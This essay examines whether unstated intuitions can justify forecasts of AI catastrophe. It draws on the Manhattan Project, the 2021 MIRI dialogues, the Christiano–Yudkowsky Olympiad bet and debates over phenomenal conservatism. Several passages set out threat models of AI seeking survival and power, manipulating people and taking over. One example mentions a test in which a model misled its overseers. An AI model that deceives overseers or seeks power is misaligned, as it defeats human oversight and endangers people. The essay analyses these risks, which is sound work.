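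In 1942, during the first atomic bomb project, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might set off fusion in the atmosphere's nitrogen and end all life on earth. Leading physicists thought this implausible on the basis of what MacKenzie and Spinardi call their common sense. Their intuition about this unprecedented catastrophe was right, but they also made detailed calculations from well-established knowledge of nuclear forces, and these supported it. Nobody has an equally well-established theory of how highly capable AI systems will behave.

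Some of the same experts had poor intuitions about other parts of the project. Eugene Wigner told Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be easy once the plutonium was ready. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would direct the laboratory, thought three experienced physicists and perhaps three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. Less than three years after the laboratory opened, it had about 3,000 technical staff. The physicists understood nuclear forces well but had little experience of turning that understanding into a working weapon.

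### Which kinds could support a probability of catastrophe

Relational tacit knowledge is the best candidate for supporting a probability of AI catastrophe. A researcher may have read about hundreds of experiments on AI systems and remember the general impression they left, without having written down which ones changed their mind. The results of those experiments can bear on an event that has never happened, just as facts about nuclear forces bore on whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. The researcher could also make most of this knowledge explicit by going back through the experiments.

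Somatic knowledge is a worse fit. Physical skills like balance are irrelevant to AI risk, but an expert's trained perception might be relevant. People usually acquire such perception by seeing many cases and learning how they ended, and nobody has been through an AI catastrophe. Researchers might still learn to sense smaller problems, such as a training run that is about to go wrong, but it is doubtful that this would help with much more capable systems. Thornton describes Polynesian navigators who could sail small canoes across hundreds of miles of open sea but could not explain on dry land how they did it. Their skill worked only in the seas and winds they knew. Observers can make perceptual skills partly explicit by studying which cues the experts use.

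Collective tacit knowledge is harder to judge. One of Collins's examples is knowing when to continue "2, 4, 6, 8" with "10, 12, 14" and when with "who do we appreciate?". Members of a group share a sense of what counts as continuing in the same way. AI safety researchers may share a sense of which arguments are serious and which proposals are naive, and some claim to have a security mindset, a habit of looking for hidden ways things could fail. These habits of judgment could contain insight about unprecedented events, but they could also contain shared mistakes. Agreement among members doesn't help separate the two, because they learned to judge from one another. An outsider can acquire much of this knowledge by spending time in the group, but may also pick up its errors.

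A forecaster who gives no reasons might be unable to state them, might not have tried, or might be unwilling to. Definitions of tacit knowledge often don't distinguish the first two. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes Spinardi and MacKenzie's definition, which covers knowledge that has not been put into words and "perhaps cannot" be. A listener should find out which of the three explanations applies.

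If the forecaster hasn't tried to explain their probability, the listener can ask them to. The forecaster could start with what would change the number, or with the example that worries them most. Even an incomplete answer is useful, and a forecaster who can't give one still learns something from trying.

A forecaster who won't share their grounds is keeping a secret, and the knowledge may not be tacit to them. They may have seen test results they promised an employer to keep confidential, or they may fear that describing a way to cause a disaster would help someone do it. The listener can still ask what kind of evidence it is and whether anyone else with access to it has reached the same probability. Direct questions help, as Collins found when the laser scientists admitted to holding information back only after he pressed them on technical details.

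"I can't say" is the strongest of these claims, and it carries more weight from someone who has tried to explain what they know. The weapons designer who abandoned his textbook had seriously tried, and designers could point to years of tests as evidence of their skill. If a forecaster has tried and failed to explain a 60% probability, a listener can't tell from the failure alone whether the forecaster has knowledge that is hard to express or no such knowledge at all.

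## Claims of hard-to-convey understanding in the 2021 MIRI dialogues

Yudkowsky has tried to explain his pessimism for years and has only partly succeeded. In September 2021 he began a series of typed conversations on Discord with less pessimistic researchers. Soares moderated, and MIRI published the logs with very little editing. In them, Yudkowsky tries to put his grounds into words for listeners who knew the field and wanted to understand him.

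### What he could state and what he could not

Much of Yudkowsky's case was explicit. *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, the last log of the series, records the two discussing a summary of it that the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah had drafted for his newsletter. In Shah's version, developers will keep improving AI until a system destroys the world or someone uses one to stop everyone else from building such a system. Either way, the system must produce plans with enormous effects. The simplest way to get such plans is reasoning that forecasts consequences, looks for obstacles and finds routes around them, which Yudkowsky calls consequentialism. Developers select systems for impressive results, which does not determine the goals the plans serve. Since survival and power help with most goals, the likely result is extinction.

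Yudkowsky corrected some of the wording and asked Shah not to call this his "main argument", because he had shaped his answers to fit another researcher's questions. A reader can still dispute each step of the argument.

Yudkowsky could not convey why dangerous abilities would come bundled with useful ones. The other researcher, Richard Ngo, hoped that AI could help solve alignment before it became dangerous. He suggested that people might build an AI that proves theorems far better than any human but has no goals in the real world, and the two spent much of their first conversation on this idea. Yudkowsky thought that proving theorems, doing science and taking over the world draw on much of the same underlying thinking. He compared this to how a system that learns to drive red cars can very nearly drive blue ones, whether or not its developers wanted that. In his view, people who propose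 an AI that does one thing but not another often fail to see what the two have in common, and seeing it takes a deep theoretical grasp of intelligence that is hard to convey.

Ngo asked Yudkowsky for the details. Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't had much luck explaining them to anyone, and that some things "defeat my abilities as an explainer". He did offer parts of an explanation, such as that a scientist has to invent hypotheses about the real world and plan experiments to distinguish them, which already involves choosing actions for their consequences. He was also working on a written account with the forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra, and had learned from the attempt how much there was to cover. At least some of his understanding was therefore relational tacit knowledge in Collins's sense, which people can put into words with enough effort.

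Yudkowsky also pointed to evidence that others could check. He said that in their 2008 debate, Hanson had expected AI to need separate training for many specific tasks. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, generalised much more widely than that, and its design was simpler than Yudkowsky had expected. But Ngo thought GPT-3 was also partial evidence against Yudkowsky's view, because it could do a range of reasoning tasks without being much of an agent.

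When Ngo and Yudkowsky talked again, the difficulty came up over the concept of utility. In expected utility theory, an agent weighs each possible outcome by how much it wants that outcome and how likely it is. Yudkowsky told Ngo that to have the concept as he had it, "you would have to do homework exercises I don't know how to prescribe". One set might be to take agents whose choices seem to violate the theory and work out, a few dozen times, how to drain money from them. For example, someone who prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry and a cherry to an apple will pay a little for each swap and end up with their original fruit and less money.

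Yudkowsky thought such practice would teach people to recognise the pattern in cases where nobody is consciously thinking about goals or probabilities. He said that using generalisations like this was a large part of how he knew what he knew, and that trying to convey the real source of that knowledge "feels doomed".

This plausibly describes a skill of recognition, and the exercises have answers, since a scheme for draining money from someone either works or fails. A person could do all of them correctly, though, and still not know what an AI system built by current methods will want. The exercises train the ability to spot the pattern in choices, but they give no feedback on whether the first very powerful AI systems will fit the pattern closely enough to be lethal.

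Yudkowsky was also reluctant to give a number. Ngo asked how likely it was that humanity would be saved by a "miracle", Yudkowsky's word for a development that his model did not lead him to expect. Yudkowsky said he did not find probabilities especially helpful there and would probably not publish one if he had it. When Ngo pressed him, he said less than 10%, and added that this figure mostly reflected how badly prepared people were to take advantage of a miracle. Someone who shared his view of AI but expected people to prepare better could reasonably give a higher figure.

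### Whether to move before understanding

Yudkowsky could not convey the understanding itself, so he argued that a listener could do without it. He reasoned that people who don't know what proving theorems requires will imagine that this ability is more separate from others than it is. If they learned which abilities humans doing mathematics reuse from making stone tools and dealing with other people, they would find it more plausible that an AI good at mathematics would also be good at manipulating people. Since they can predict which way this knowledge would shift their view, they should shift it now. Yudkowsky said that when he can see how some homework would change his mind, he changes it and skips the homework.

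The principle behind this is sound. A person's present credence should equal the average of the credences they might have after learning something, weighted by how likely each is. Someone who is certain that tomorrow's report will raise their estimate to 40% has no good reason to stay at 10% today. Yudkowsky complained that people are astonished when an AI breakthrough makes advanced AI seem closer, although they could have expected breakthroughs. His complaint is fair when applied to anyone whose estimates jump in the same direction with every piece of news.

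But a listener is rarely certain that the understanding exists. Suppose they think there is a 5% chance that Yudkowsky has seen something real, and they would put the probability of catastrophe at 90% if he has and about 5.8% if he hasn't. Their overall credence is then 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.058, or about 10%. That figure already accounts for how much the understanding would move them if it were real, so telling them again that it would is no reason to change it.

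Evidence that the understanding is real would change the listener's credence in catastrophe. If the listener came to think this 30% likely, that credence would rise to 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.058, or about 31%. The argument for raising one's credence now therefore works only for people who have not yet taken this possibility into account, or who have some independent reason to trust the speaker.

A listener may also expect to be persuaded without expecting to learn anything. Someone who spent a year doing an astrologer's exercises might well come to see the influence of the planets everywhere. Yudkowsky specified that he meant knowing the truth about a subject, but the dispute is about whether his model of intelligence is true. He was aware of this danger and contrasted his generalisations with empty ones, such as the claim that capitalism is responsible for everything wrong with the world. People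 can extend such claims to any case because they rule nothing out. But people who hold empty theories also feel that they are seeing a pattern others miss.

In the most direct reply, Ngo accepted that ignorance might make him separate abilities that belong together, but said there was also an opposite bias, because people who don't know how different abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed at once, saying that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears would be much more inclined to assume that any being that can see can also hear.

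This concession greatly weakens the argument. If ignorance can bias an estimate in either direction, a listener can't correct for it without knowing which bias is larger in this case. That requires knowing what proving theorems and taking over the world have in common, which Yudkowsky had been unable to explain.

### Predictions in place of an explanation

Ngo also asked what expected utility theory had successfully predicted. He found it strange that a theory could have such strong implications for things nobody can yet check but none for things people can. Yudkowsky answered that the theory does yield predictions, but they look like common sense. For example, people want some things more than others, and if a regulation stops someone from making money one way, they will look for another. He thought Ngo was imagining something far more complicated than he meant.

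Ngo was not satisfied, because people easily overestimate how strongly existing data favor an elegant theory. He thought advance predictions were almost the only reliable protection against this. Yudkowsky replied that there are only two major examples of general intelligence to learn from, natural selection and humans, and that people who refuse to reason from them end up relying on other theories without admitting it. He pointed out that good political forecasters make well-calibrated predictions without a clearly stated theory. He said he had lowered his confidence because he lacked advance predictions, and that he would speak differently about a perpetual motion machine, which he could rule out.

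Yudkowsky was right that nobody needs a finished theory to forecast well, but people trust political forecasters because of their track records, so the comparison with them helps his case less than it seems to.

Ngo later explained that he did not think every good idea has to produce a famous prediction. His problem was that he did not have Yudkowsky's abstraction in his own head. When Yudkowsky said that something followed from consequentialism, Ngo couldn't tell whether the concept was precise enough to imply anything. He would have had much the same trouble if the investor George Soros had told him that something followed from Soros's theory of reflexivity. A full explanation would have been the most reliable way to find out, and impressive advance predictions were his fallback. He compared asking for such predictions to asking people to bet, which helps separate real predictions from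 explanations made up afterwards.

Yudkowsky objected that ideas like probability theory and calculus are tools for organising what we know. He argued that we should ask how we know the world fits the abstraction, rather than ask Newton to prove that calculus is powerful before looking at his account of the planets. Ngo accepted this for calculus, because its application to mechanics is so clearly defined that there is little room for confusion. He thought consequentialism was harder to apply safely. He put evolutionary theory somewhere in between, since people often apply it carelessly to things like culture.

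Shah's case was different, because he agreed with a good deal of the reasoning. He accepted that high-impact plans need consequentialist reasoning, that such reasoning is a major danger and that people will build systems capable of it. He remained more optimistic than Yudkowsky for three reasons:

- Partial measures, such as building AI that states plans without carrying them out, might prevent extinction until AI is capable enough to end the danger.
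- The goals that AI systems acquire might turn out good enough without much work on alignment.
- People might coordinate to avoid the riskiest projects.

A forecaster who treats every disagreement as a failure to understand cannot learn from disagreement, and replying that Shah had missed the deeper point risks this mistake.

Yudkowsky similarly complained that the optimists kept their descriptions abstract because their plans look much worse in detail. Someone who talks about "an AGI that just helps humans" can picture it designing molecular factories when asked whether it is powerful, and giving a mathematician a hint when asked whether it is safe. He had a point, since an optimist who never says what the AI will do also relies on unstated grounds.

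Yudkowsky applied the same thought to Christiano, who expected AI to develop much as other technologies have, with early versions mattering little and later ones improving rapidly but fairly continuously. He suspected that Christiano and the researcher Carl Shulman might be using a "sophisticated but wordless" model when they drew lessons for AI from the history of bridges and ships. In their exchange on technological progress, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky repeatedly discussed what would count as a test. Yudkowsky said he worried so much about AI because he expected it to be different from earlier technologies. Christiano wished this would lead to a prediction that people could check before the end of the world.

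Yudkowsky and Christiano found it very difficult to agree on a bet. As they discussed with Cotra in a later log, each thought his own view followed from the present state of the world, so each was disappointed when he asked the other for a bold prediction. Cotra reminded Yudkowsky that Christiano had offered to bet on any quantity he chose. Yudkowsky expected such a bet to fail, because both of them would predict that the measured trends would continue. If the two views differ only about the last stage, evidence from earlier stages can't favor Yudkowsky's view, even if he is right.

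Yudkowsky admitted that in his debate with Hanson he had concentrated on AI systems that improve themselves, and had missed the possibility that developers would get powerful systems simply by using far more computing power. He maintained that his argument about self-improvement was correct, but that other things had happened first. He also said it was plausible that he was wrong about other things in similar ways. Sound reasoning about self-improvement could therefore still lead to a bad forecast, and the same might be true of his reasoning about consequentialism.

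### "AGI Ruin" and the dispute over explaining

In June 2022 Yudkowsky set out many more of his grounds as 43 numbered points in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, so critics could now dispute them one by one. But he also wrote that reading the list could not make anyone a core alignment researcher, because that takes the ability to write such a list without prompting.

Christiano answered later that month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed that powerful AI systems have a good chance of permanently taking power from humanity. He regarded Yudkowsky's list as mostly a work of rhetoric or teaching, and rejected the idea that other researchers' failure to write such a list showed they were unlikely to contribute. He also thought Yudkowsky inferred too much about the difficulty of alignment from his own attempts to solve it, when society had put very little effort into the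 problem.

In a comment on Christiano's post, Ngo argued that if Yudkowsky understood his key ideas well enough to justify his confidence, he would not have found them so hard to explain. This is too strong as a general rule, since the nuclear weapons designers and Collins's laser builders could not fully explain their skill. But people could see whether their devices worked. A forecaster whose ideas have passed no such test has to rely much more on explanation, so Ngo's objection is considerably stronger against Yudkowsky than it would have been against the designers.

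### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually found something to disagree about in public. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (February 2022), Christiano recorded forecasts they had made the previous November about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students with six problems over two days. They forecast whether, in at least one year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before the contest would be able to win a gold medal under its time limits. Christiano said 8% and Yudkowsky said at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. Christiano also gave 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem.

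They worked out in advance how much credit each would gain. Yudkowsky thought an AI gold twice as probable as Christiano did, so if an AI won gold, he would gain one "bit" of credit (a factor of two). If none did, Christiano would gain only about an eighth of a bit, because his 92% forecast of that outcome was only about 1.1 times Yudkowsky's 84%. Christiano at first wrote that if an AI won gold, someone who had given the two men equal weight should give Yudkowsky twice as much. After a commenter objected that this was far too strong for a question neither man had studied closely, Christiano moved the suggestion to a footnote and said it would be reasonable not to update much.

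In July 2025 both Google DeepMind and OpenAI announced gold-level results. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that the Olympiad certified Google's result, while OpenAI tested its model on the problems without entering. OpenAI's announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, reported a score of 35 out of 42 for solving the first five of the six problems. The prediction market on the question resolved in Yudkowsky's favor, and a commenter on Christiano's post reports that Christiano confirmed the outcome.

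Yudkowsky won, but neither forecast was good. His 16% has a Brier score of 0.71 and Christiano's 8% has a score of 0.85, where lower is better. An uninformed guess of 50% would have scored 0.25.

The bet also probably did not test the understanding Yudkowsky found so hard to convey. Christiano had said beforehand that it was mostly a test of his own intuition about a field he had never worked in. He thought he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems, so the result would not bear much on deep facts about intelligence. He did expect a gold medal to change his views on other questions, perhaps raising his probability of a "hard takeoff", a sudden jump in AI capability, from 30% to 50%. By Christiano's own account, then, losing the bet was evidence for the kind of future Yudkowsky had been warning about, even if it was not much of a test of the understanding behind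 those warnings.

Christiano's 8% also shows how an intuition can fail. In a note on the market page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, he recalls that his snap judgment had been that gold by 2025 was totally out of reach. Within a week, before any new progress in AI, he raised his estimate a lot because he looked up the problems and the scores needed for a medal. He called this a classic case of overestimating how difficult the tasks in one's own field are. According to a commenter on the bet, he had attended the Olympiad in 2008, so he knew the contest firsthand. A few hours spent on the details corrected much of the error, but he suspected that his first impression still lowered his final estimate.

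*We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that follows trends in AI, gives a reason for caution about the result. Epoch found that the five problems both systems solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything any system had solved. The same systems might have missed gold on a different set of problems. The 2025 contest also did not contradict Christiano's 4% forecast about the hardest problem.

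### Scaling and theorem-provers since 2021

In his first conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky said he suspected that "Stack More Layers", meaning ever larger versions of GPT-3, would not lead to true general intelligence by itself, because GPT-3 had memorised huge numbers of shallow patterns. He noted that some game-playing systems could search more deeply when given more computing power for a single problem, but GPT-3 could not. He expected the system that kills everyone to have this ability.

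Language models have since gone much further than GPT-3, and Epoch describes both Olympiad winners as experimental language models. But developers didn't achieve this only by making models larger. In 2024 OpenAI introduced models that use more computing time on harder problems, which is roughly the dial Yudkowsky described. He was right that something was missing, but developers were able to add it to language models.

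It is hard to say how much credit this deserves. He called his view a suspicion, and he and Ngo never agreed on what would count as true general intelligence. He also declined to say what he thought was missing, to avoid helping anyone build it. That part of his view was secret, so listeners could not have checked it even if it was exactly right.

The Olympiad results support Ngo less than they seem to. AI systems can now prove difficult theorems and have not tried to take over the world, but Yudkowsky had allowed for this. He told Ngo that a superhuman prover of formal theorems without agency might be much easier to build than other powerful systems, and that he would make building one his priority if it could save the world. He claimed that the work which could save the world, such as alignment research, would need the more dangerous kind of thinking.

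By 2026 companies were using one kind of system, the language model, for mathematics, programming and long tasks that involve taking actions on a computer, as Yudkowsky's picture of shared abilities would suggest. However, developers deliberately trained the models to act as well as to reason, and Ngo had argued that this kind of training is what makes a system more of an agent. To separate the two views, someone would have to train a system only on mathematics until it was far better than any human, then see whether it had also learned to pursue goals in the world.

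## Whether an intuition counts as evidence

Nobody has run that experiment. Until someone does, a forecaster who shares Yudkowsky's pessimism and can't explain it may have little to go on except that catastrophe seems likely to them. Some philosophers think this already gives the forecaster some justification.

### Phenomenal conservatism

Michael Huemer's *Skepticism and the Veil of Perception* (2001) introduced the principle of phenomenal conservatism, which holds that if something seems to you to be so, you thereby have at least prima facie justification for believing it. His *Compassionate Phenomenal Conservatism* (2007) revised the principle so that, in the absence of defeaters (reasons for doubt), you have "at least some degree of justification" for believing what seems to you to be so. Huemer added "some degree" because a weak and wavering impression shouldn't fully justify a belief.

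Huemer counts perceptions, memories and intuitions as seemings. A seeming differs from a belief, since a straight stick in water still looks bent to people who know it is straight. It also differs from a wish, which may be the only reason someone is inclined to believe that they will go to heaven.

One of his examples is the principle that for any condition, there is a set of all the things that meet it. Philosophers once believed this because it seemed true, and it still seems right. But it is false, because the condition "is a set that does not contain itself" leads to a contradiction. So an intuition can be strong, shared by specialists and wrong. In this case people found the mistake by further argument, not by thinking harder about the intuition.

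In *The Skeptic and the Dogmatist*, Pryor (2000) defends a similar view about perception alone, which he calls dogmatism. If you seem to see a hand, you have justification for believing that there is a hand, even if you haven't thought about whether your eyes are reliable and can't give an argument that would persuade someone who doubts your senses. Pryor's view does not cover forecasts, but people who cite tacit grounds need something like his main idea, that a person can be justified in a belief without being able to argue for it.

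Huemer's best-known argument is that people who reject his principle undermine their own position. He claims that people base their beliefs on how things seem to them, and that a belief is justified only if it is based on something that supports it. His example is Henry, who knows good arguments for evolution but stubbornly rejects them until a tarot reader tells him the theory is true. Henry's belief is unjustified because it rests on the tarot reading. If how things seem never supported any belief, every belief based on how things seem would be unjustified too, including the critic's belief that Huemer is wrong.

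The philosopher Laurence BonJour replied that perhaps only some kinds of seeming justify beliefs. Huemer answers that critics then have to find a relevant difference between the kinds, and can't just exempt the seemings they rely on. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Conservatism*, which Huemer wrote, reports a better objection. A seeming might justify a belief only under certain background conditions, which need not be among the person's reasons. Similarly, a driver can learn from a fuel gauge how much fuel is left only if the gauge is connected to the tank, though the driver never thinks about the wiring.

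Huemer's argument therefore shows that we have to trust some seemings, but not that we have to trust a feeling about AI. Philosophers still disagree about how strong the principle should be. *The problem of mutual defeat in strong phenomenal conservatism* (2026) argues that defenders of the principle should adopt a weaker version.

### What the principle would give a forecaster

If phenomenal conservatism is true, a forecaster to whom catastrophe seems likely has some justification for believing that it is likely, without first having to give reasons. But someone like LeCun would equally have some justification for believing that catastrophe is unlikely, if it seems far-fetched to him. In either case, the justification may be very weak. In his encyclopedia entry, Huemer notes that a belief with extremely serious consequences may need more justification before anyone acts on it.

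Defeaters can remove even that support. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the belief is false, as when a stick looks bent in water but feels straight. An undercutting defeater is evidence that the impression is unreliable, whether or not it is right, as when you learn that a red lamp is shining on an object that looks red. A forecaster who feels that AI catastrophe is likely would have a rebutting defeater if alignment methods kept working as AI systems became far more capable. They would have an undercutting defeater if they learned that equally well-informed people have the opposite impression.

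Many forecasters probably already have undercutting defeaters. Huemer accepts that careless impressions usually don't justify beliefs, because we know that carelessness leads to mistakes. Forecasters who have read Kahneman and Tversky likewise know that people tend to be overconfident when they have only the facts of a single case.

The principle also applies only to the person who has the seeming. If catastrophe seems unlikely to a listener, the principle gives that listener no justification for believing the forecaster. The listener knows only that the forecaster has a certain impression, and must decide what that indicates.

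### The wishful prospector

The philosopher Peter Markie objected to phenomenal conservatism because a seeming can have a bad cause. In his example, quoted in full in McGrath's *Phenomenal Conservatism and Cognitive Penetration* (2013), an experienced gold prospector and a novice look at the same pebble, which is gold. It seems to the expert to be gold because of a trained skill, and to the novice because the novice badly wants to find gold. Phenomenal conservatism gives both of them some justification. Markie thinks wishful thinking shouldn't make the novice's belief as justified as the expert's.

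Defenders reply that a real novice would have a defeater. Tucker points out in *If Dogmatists Have a Problem with Cognitive Penetration, You Do Too* that the novice would normally know that they have never learned to tell gold from fool's gold. Some defenders accept that the belief is justified if the novice doesn't know this. Tucker sometimes feels that the novice has no justification at all, so he mainly argues that rival theories have the same problem or a worse one, including reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. If he is right, critics can't use the example to favor their own theories, but this would not show that phenomenal conservatism is true.

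McGrath concludes that the principle fails as it stands. He would keep it only for seemings that are not based on the person's other mental states in roughly the way a conclusion is based on premises.

An AI forecaster could be in either prospector's position. Someone might sense danger because they have worked with AI systems for years, or because they want to be among the few who see what is coming. An executive's sense that everything will be fine may come from wanting the company to succeed. None of them can tell from the feeling alone where it comes from. The defenders' reply doesn't help a forecaster much, because it implies that people who know they have never learned to judge such questions have a defeater.

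### Fear that shapes what people see

Fear can have the same effect as desire. Siegel, in *The Epistemic Impact of the Etiology of Experience*, describes a woman who suspects for no good reason that there is a gun in her fridge. When she opens the door, her fear makes her see one. Siegel thinks this gives her little or no further reason to be afraid, though she may think it confirms her suspicion. In another example, Jill's fear that Jack is angry with her makes his face look angry to her.

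Siegel argues that an experience provides less justification than usual if it comes from an irrational process. She exempts experiences shaped by expertise, and leaves open whether a hallucination caused by a drug also provides less justification.

One of the defenders' replies in Huemer's entry is that critics confuse Jill with her belief. On this view, she is irrational, but her belief is reasonable given how Jack looks to her. Siegel acknowledges in *Weakening the power of experience* that it can seem plausible both that Jill's fear weakens her reason to believe her eyes and that it doesn't.

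A forecaster can avoid Jill's mistake without settling this dispute. Suppose someone who already fears AI reads about a test in which a model misled its overseers. The result seems sinister to them, though a colleague thinks the test was badly designed. If they raise their probability of catastrophe because of that impression, they may be counting their original fear twice. Optimists can make the same mistake by dismissing every worrying result as a bug. Both could guard against this by writing down, before a test, which results would change their minds.

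Siegel also discusses an experiment by the psychologist Keith Payne. White American participants briefly saw a picture of a face and then had to say quickly whether an object was a tool or a gun. They mistook pliers for a gun more often after seeing a Black man's face than a White man's. In an unpublished follow-up, Payne also asked them after each trial whether they had seen the object, had just known what it was, or had guessed. Participants who said they had seen it made no errors. Those who mistook tools for guns overwhelmingly said they had just known. Split-second judgments differ greatly from forecasts, but the result suggests that a stereotype can feel like knowledge.

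### The conflict with Bayes' rule

White (2006) argues in *Problems for Dogmatism* that an appearance can justify a belief only if you already have independent justification for thinking that the appearance is not misleading. This problem does not depend on wishes or fears. Part of his case uses Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on new evidence.

The argument is easier to follow with an example that McBride (2017), in *A Puzzle for Dogmatism*, uses: a table that looks red might be red, or might be white with red lights shining on it. Suppose that before you look at the table, you have these credences:

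- 50% that it is red
- 40% that it is white in ordinary light
- 10% that it is white with red lights shining on it

You look, and the table seems red. This rules out a white table in ordinary light. The remaining two possibilities had a combined probability of 60%, so you divide each by 0.6. Your credence that the table is red rises from 50% to about 83%. Your credence that it is white under red lights also rises, from 10% to about 17%, because red lights would make a white table look red.

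Your credence that there is no trick therefore falls from 90% to 83%. A red table is not a white table under red lights, so your credence that the table is red can't exceed 83%. So your earlier confidence that there was no trick limits how far the table's appearance can raise your credence that it is red. This is a problem for Pryor and Huemer, who think the appearance can justify the belief by itself.

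Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that no catastrophe is coming but that they will feel as if one is anyway. That feeling, however strong, can't justify a credence in catastrophe above 50%.

The most direct reply is Moretti's *The Bayesian Objection*, which argues that White's calculation uses the wrong evidence. White updates on the belief "it appears to me that this is a hand", which is what you would expect if the hand were a good fake. But the appearance itself represents that there is a hand, which rules out a fake. Moretti therefore finds it implausible that the appearance should make you more suspicious of a fake, even if your belief about the appearance should.

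Moretti may be right about the person who has the seeming, but his reply doesn't apply to a listener. Someone who hears that catastrophe seems likely to another person has only a belief about that person's impression, and White's calculation is correct for that kind of evidence.

### Intuitions and track records

A listener can instead treat an intuition like any other evidence. On a common account, a fact is evidence for a claim exactly when the fact is more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. The philosopher Nevin Climenhaga argued in 2018 that philosophers do use intuitions as evidence, and this account explains how they could be right to do so. The listener then needs to know how reliable the speaker's intuitions are, just as someone reading an instrument needs to know how accurate it is.

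Suppose a listener's credence in catastrophe is 10%. They think a forecaster would have a strong sense of doom 80% of the time if a catastrophe were coming, and 40% of the time if it weren't. Of 100 possible futures, 10 contain a catastrophe, and the forecaster has the feeling in 8 of them. The other 90 contain no catastrophe, but the forecaster has the feeling in 36. So 8 of the 44 futures with the feeling contain a catastrophe, and the listener should raise their credence to about 18%. If the forecaster is a pessimist who would feel this way 80% of the time in either case, the listener should stay at 10%. For the listener to reach 60%, the feeling would have to be 13.5 times as probable if a catastrophe were coming as if it weren't.

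This is why the question depends on track records. People can test a smoke alarm by counting how often it rings with and without a fire. Testing a forecaster similarly requires counting both the problems they foresaw and their false alarms. Someone who predicted every failure of an AI system last year may also have predicted fifty that never happened. For AI catastrophe, the track record has to come from related questions, and the listener must judge how much it carries over.

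In *The Limits of Experience*, Kriegel makes a similar demand even of perception. He asks why having a certain feeling should suggest that a belief is true, and argues that we also need justified background beliefs that such experiences indicate the truth. Huemer replies that this leads to an endless regress, because if we need evidence that our seemings are reliable, we also need evidence that this evidence is reliable, and so on.

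Huemer's reply is convincing for perception and memory as a whole, because we have nothing else to check them against. It is much less convincing for a specialised feeling about AI, which we can check using perception and memory. Huemer also says that his seemings appear reliable to him, since it seems to him that there is a table, and there is one. People can confirm ordinary impressions like this many times a day, but forecasters of catastrophe have no similar record of confirmed impressions.

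### "Likely" and "60%"

Even a trustworthy intuition may not support a precise number. According to phenomenal conservatism, if something seems true to you, you have some justification for believing it. On this view, an intuition would justify an estimate of 60% only if it seemed to the forecaster that the probability is 60%, not merely that catastrophe is likely.

Another of Markie's objections imagines someone to whom it suddenly seems, for no reason, that a walnut tree was planted on April 24, 1914. Huemer's principle, phenomenal conservatism, appears to give this person some justification for believing it. In his encyclopedia entry, Huemer answers that the case is hard to imagine and asks whether a human being could have that experience. This is a reasonable defense of his principle, but it counts against precise forecasts, because it is equally hard to imagine what it would be like for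 catastrophe to seem 60% likely rather than 55% likely. It is doubtful that anyone has such an experience.

A forecaster also can't infer the probability of catastrophe from the strength of an intuition. Someone can have a vivid sense that the chance is one in ten, or a faint sense that catastrophe is nearly certain.

Forecasters can find out how precise their intuition is by comparing catastrophe with drawing a red ball from an urn of 100 balls. Suppose catastrophe seems clearly more likely than drawing red if 40 balls are red, and clearly less likely if 80 are, but the forecaster can't say for the numbers in between. Their intuition then supports a range from 40% to 80%. If they report 60%, they have chosen it because it is in the middle. They may need a single figure for a calculation, but they should also give the range.

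A long forecasting record could justify more precise probabilities. If events a forecaster rates at 60% happen more often than events they rate at 55%, the difference between the two ratings is informative, even if the forecaster can't feel it.

### The feeling of understanding

Yudkowsky claims to understand something about intelligence, which is more than having an impression that catastrophe is likely. But people can feel that they understand something when they don't, as astronomers who thought that the sun went round the earth presumably did. The philosopher J. D. Trout argued in 2002 that scientists and laypeople treat this feeling of understanding as a sign that an explanation is correct, although it comes partly from overconfidence and hindsight bias, the tendency to think after the fact that an outcome was predictable.

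Henk de Regt, a philosopher of science, replied in 2004 that the understanding scientists need is a skill, not a feeling. Scientists understand a theory if they can use it, for instance by seeing roughly what it implies without calculating exactly. Someone who understands that a gas consists of moving particles can tell at once that heating a sealed container will raise the pressure.

Treating the intuition as a skill is a fairer way to interpret Yudkowsky, who claimed to see what follows from powerful planning. Other people can also test a skill, which they can't do with a feeling. But someone can be skilled at using a false theory, as those astronomers were. Showing that the theory is true requires predictions that could have failed, which is what Ngo asked for.

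In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate on a seven-point scale how well they understood devices such as zippers, flush toilets and cylinder locks. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell, because many discovered that they couldn't explain the device. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. The first group was only 16 graduate students, but the effect also appeared in other groups. It was much weaker or absent when people rated their knowledge of procedures or the plots of films.

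"The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science" reports an experiment in which people overrated their understanding of how devices such as locks work more than their knowledge of film plots. An account of how AI would cause a catastrophe is more like an explanation of a lock than a film plot, so forecasters may tend to overrate their understanding of it too. A forecaster who feels they understand the danger should therefore try to write out each step. If they are still confident afterwards, their confidence deserves more weight than that of someone who has never tried. Yudkowsky did try to write out the steps, and he remained confident. The experiment doesn't show that he was wrong to, since it tested ordinary people on household devices.

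In 2020 the psychologist Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues showed that a feeling of insight can make an unrelated claim seem truer. Their 300 participants rated how true various statements were, some of which contained a word they had to unscramble, such as "ithlium" for "lithium" in a statement about the lightest metal. Participants rated statements as truer when they had solved the anagram, even if the statements were false. The effect was strongest when they reported an "aha" moment, at about 0.63 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. Solving the anagram gave them no evidence about whether the statement was true, but they seem to have transferred the feeling from the word to the claim.

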